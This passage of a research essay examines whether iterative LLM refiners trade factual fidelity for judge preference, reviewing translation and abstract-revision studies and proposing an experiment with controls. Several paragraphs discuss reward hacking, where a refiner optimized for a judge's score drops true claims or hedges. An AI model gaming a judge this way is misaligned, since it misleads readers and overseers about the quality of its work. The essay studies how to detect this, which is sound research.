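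Human raters are also an imperfect standard. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers judged whether rewritten scientific claims kept their meaning. Pairs of them agreed 78.9% of the time, but one found a change of meaning in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. Each revision therefore needs several raters, and the same raters should judge every refiner.

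Checking facts is harder than comparing two texts because the checker must first find the evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when the models received the right evidence instead of search results. Prompts that include notes, like the secretary's, avoid much of this difficulty.

### The closest existing studies

An experiment on the tradeoff would vary how hard a refiner works and measure preference and drift at every setting. Tan and colleagues have come closest. They varied the instruction, the number of rounds (from one to four) and the amount of text revised at once, and they hired professional translators to rate more than a million words. With a general request for a better translation, the human ratings changed as follows:

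| Model revising its own translation | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |

The model with by far the worst first translations improved on every measure. The other three gained in style but lost a little accuracy. The super-resolution algorithms showed the same pattern. However, there were only four translation models, and the accuracy losses were small.

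The instruction also changed the balance between gains in accuracy and gains in overall score. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to focus on accuracy raised an automatic judge's accuracy score by 1.0 and overall score by 2.3. The general request barely changed the accuracy score but raised the overall score by 3.6. These two results might lie on a curve relating the two kinds of gain.

The amount of text revised at once also had a large effect on how much changed. After four rounds, about 30% of the words differed from the first translation when DeepSeek-V3 revised sentence by sentence, but under 2% did when it revised whole documents. So two refiners with the same model and instruction can differ greatly in strength.

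Tan and colleagues measured accuracy against the source text, which suits translation, but they didn't count which of the draft's claims survived. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) didn't count them either in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 research abstracts ten times. With randomness turned off, the edit distance between consecutive versions fell from 0.059 in the first round to 0.0003 in the last. A Gemini judge then compared three versions of each of ten abstracts and preferred the last version every time. Its clarity score rose from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 5, while its technical fidelity score was 5.0 for every version.

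GPT-5.5's prompt included an instruction to preserve all claims, and the constant fidelity score may mean that the model did so. But the score would stay the same if the judge were too coarse to detect small losses. Wu and colleagues also measured most distances from the previous version, which can hide gradual drift.

Liao and colleagues combined claim tracking with scores from AI reviewers, but scored only single rewrites. No published study seems to have measured preference together with all three kinds of drift over a range of strengths and rounds. The design below is a proposal for such a study.

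### A proposed experiment

The experiment needs a few hundred prompts that include their own notes, each with a private brief from the prompt's writer. A base model writes the drafts, and people list and check the claims in each. The experimenters then plant one false claim and one important caveat in every draft, so they know in advance that a good refiner should fix the claim and keep the caveat.

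A simple way to vary the pressure towards a high score is to have the refiner write 1, 4, 16 or 64 revisions and keep the one a reward model scores highest. The refiner itself stays the same. The experimenters repeat this for 1, 2, 4 and 8 rounds, which gives 16 settings, and compare every version with both the first draft and the previous version. Long runs are worthwhile because early results can mislead. In Laban and colleagues' test, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty.

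The preference score has to come from a judge unrelated to the reward model, to guard against reward hacking. Ideally, the judge comes from another developer and was trained on other data, and human raters score a sample. The judge compares each revision with the draft it revises, in both orders. Every setting uses the same prompts, so the experimenters can compare results prompt by prompt, and hard prompts don't distort the averages.

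Length needs to be controlled because judges tend to prefer longer answers, which also have room for more claims. The cleanest method is to give every refiner the same word limit and compare only revisions within about 10% of the draft's length.

Each setting should also run several times. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) reports that two conclusions about unsupported claims, each drawn from a single run, no longer held when the researchers averaged five runs. If the difference in retention between two settings varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.2, then with 300 prompts the margin of error on the average difference is about 0.023, or 2.3 points. That is just small enough to detect a true difference of 5 points, which a checker with GauntletScore's error rates would shrink to 3.

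Four controls show what the measurements mean:

| Control | What to expect | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| A refiner that copies the draft | Half the comparisons won, retention of 1 | Any other result is measurement error |
| A paraphrase with the same meaning | Retention close to 1 | Shows false alarms, and how much wording alone affects preference |
| A fresh answer from the base model | Half the comparisons won | Shows how many claims recur without any revision |
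| The refiner answering without the draft | Unknown | Shows whether the draft has any influence |

The paraphrase is the hardest to make, since models often change the certainty of a sentence when they paraphrase it. People have to check each one for this and confirm that the wording changed. Two nearly identical texts will always pass a check of meaning alone, so *perturber* (2026), a tool that rewrites text while preserving its meaning, pairs a judge's verdict on meaning with edit distance.

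Tao and colleagues used the fresh answer as a comparison for accuracy, and here it would also give a baseline for retention. If two independent answers share 60% of their claims, a refiner with 62% retention is hardly revising the draft. The last control would settle whether DiffPO revises the draft or writes its own answer. A refiner is writing its own answer if it gets the same preference score and retention with and without the draft.

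### Telling a real tradeoff from a poor refiner

Each graph has the preference score on the horizontal axis. One shows the share of true claims lost, and the others show errors corrected, false claims added, changes in certainty, and points of the private brief that the revision violates. Corrections need their own graph because a refiner that raises its preference score by fixing errors would otherwise seem to be sacrificing fidelity to do so.

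A falling retention curve for one refiner is weak evidence of a tradeoff, because the refiner may simply be poor. Suppose that refiner A wins 70% of comparisons and keeps 75% of the true claims, while refiner B also wins 70% but keeps 95%. A could have kept more claims without winning fewer comparisons. A real tradeoff would show in the best retention that any refiner achieves at each level of preference. If that limit falls as preference rises, even for strong models told to keep every claim and for skilled human editors, then some of the loss is probably unavoidable at higher preference scores.

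Even then, picking the best from a fixed set of revisions can produce a falling limit by itself, as with the translation candidates in Flamich and colleagues' experiment. The test is whether the limit flattens as the experimenters add better refiners and more revisions. If it keeps rising towards full retention, the earlier slope came from a shortage of good candidates.

A more direct test is to restore the lost claim. The experimenters take a revision that won after dropping the claim about the sun, put that claim back, and cut an equal number of words that carry no claim. If the new version wins as often, dropping the claim did not help the revision win. If it wins less often, the judge prefers the answer without the claim.

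Liao and colleagues ran the opposite test, and their result shows why it is risky to assume which way a judge leans. They had a program delete only the added qualifications from rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns. The AI reviewers' overall scores fell by 0.82 out of 10, so these reviewers rewarded caution, even though the two students had judged most of the qualifications they checked redundant. Four human readers, by contrast, found GPT-6 Astra's rewrites of this kind harder to read than its lightly polished ones. The AI reviewers may have liked the qualifications because they were told to consider whether claims matched the evidence. Length may also explain part of the effect, since scores fell by 0.41 for the smallest cuts and 1.24 for the largest.

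Testing how confidence affects a judge's preference requires pairs of sentences that differ only in confidence. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes how to make them. A model rewrites a well-supported sentence to claim more than the evidence allows, while keeping every fact and almost the same length. If the judge prefers the overstated versions, refiners that optimize for its score will be rewarded for dropping words like "may".

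Violations of the private brief need a different test, because the refiner may lack information about what the user wanted. The experimenters can rerun every setting with the brief included in the prompt. If the violations disappear and the preference score holds up, missing information caused them, and asking the user a question would have helped. If the violations remain, the refiner is failing to follow the brief even when the prompt includes it.
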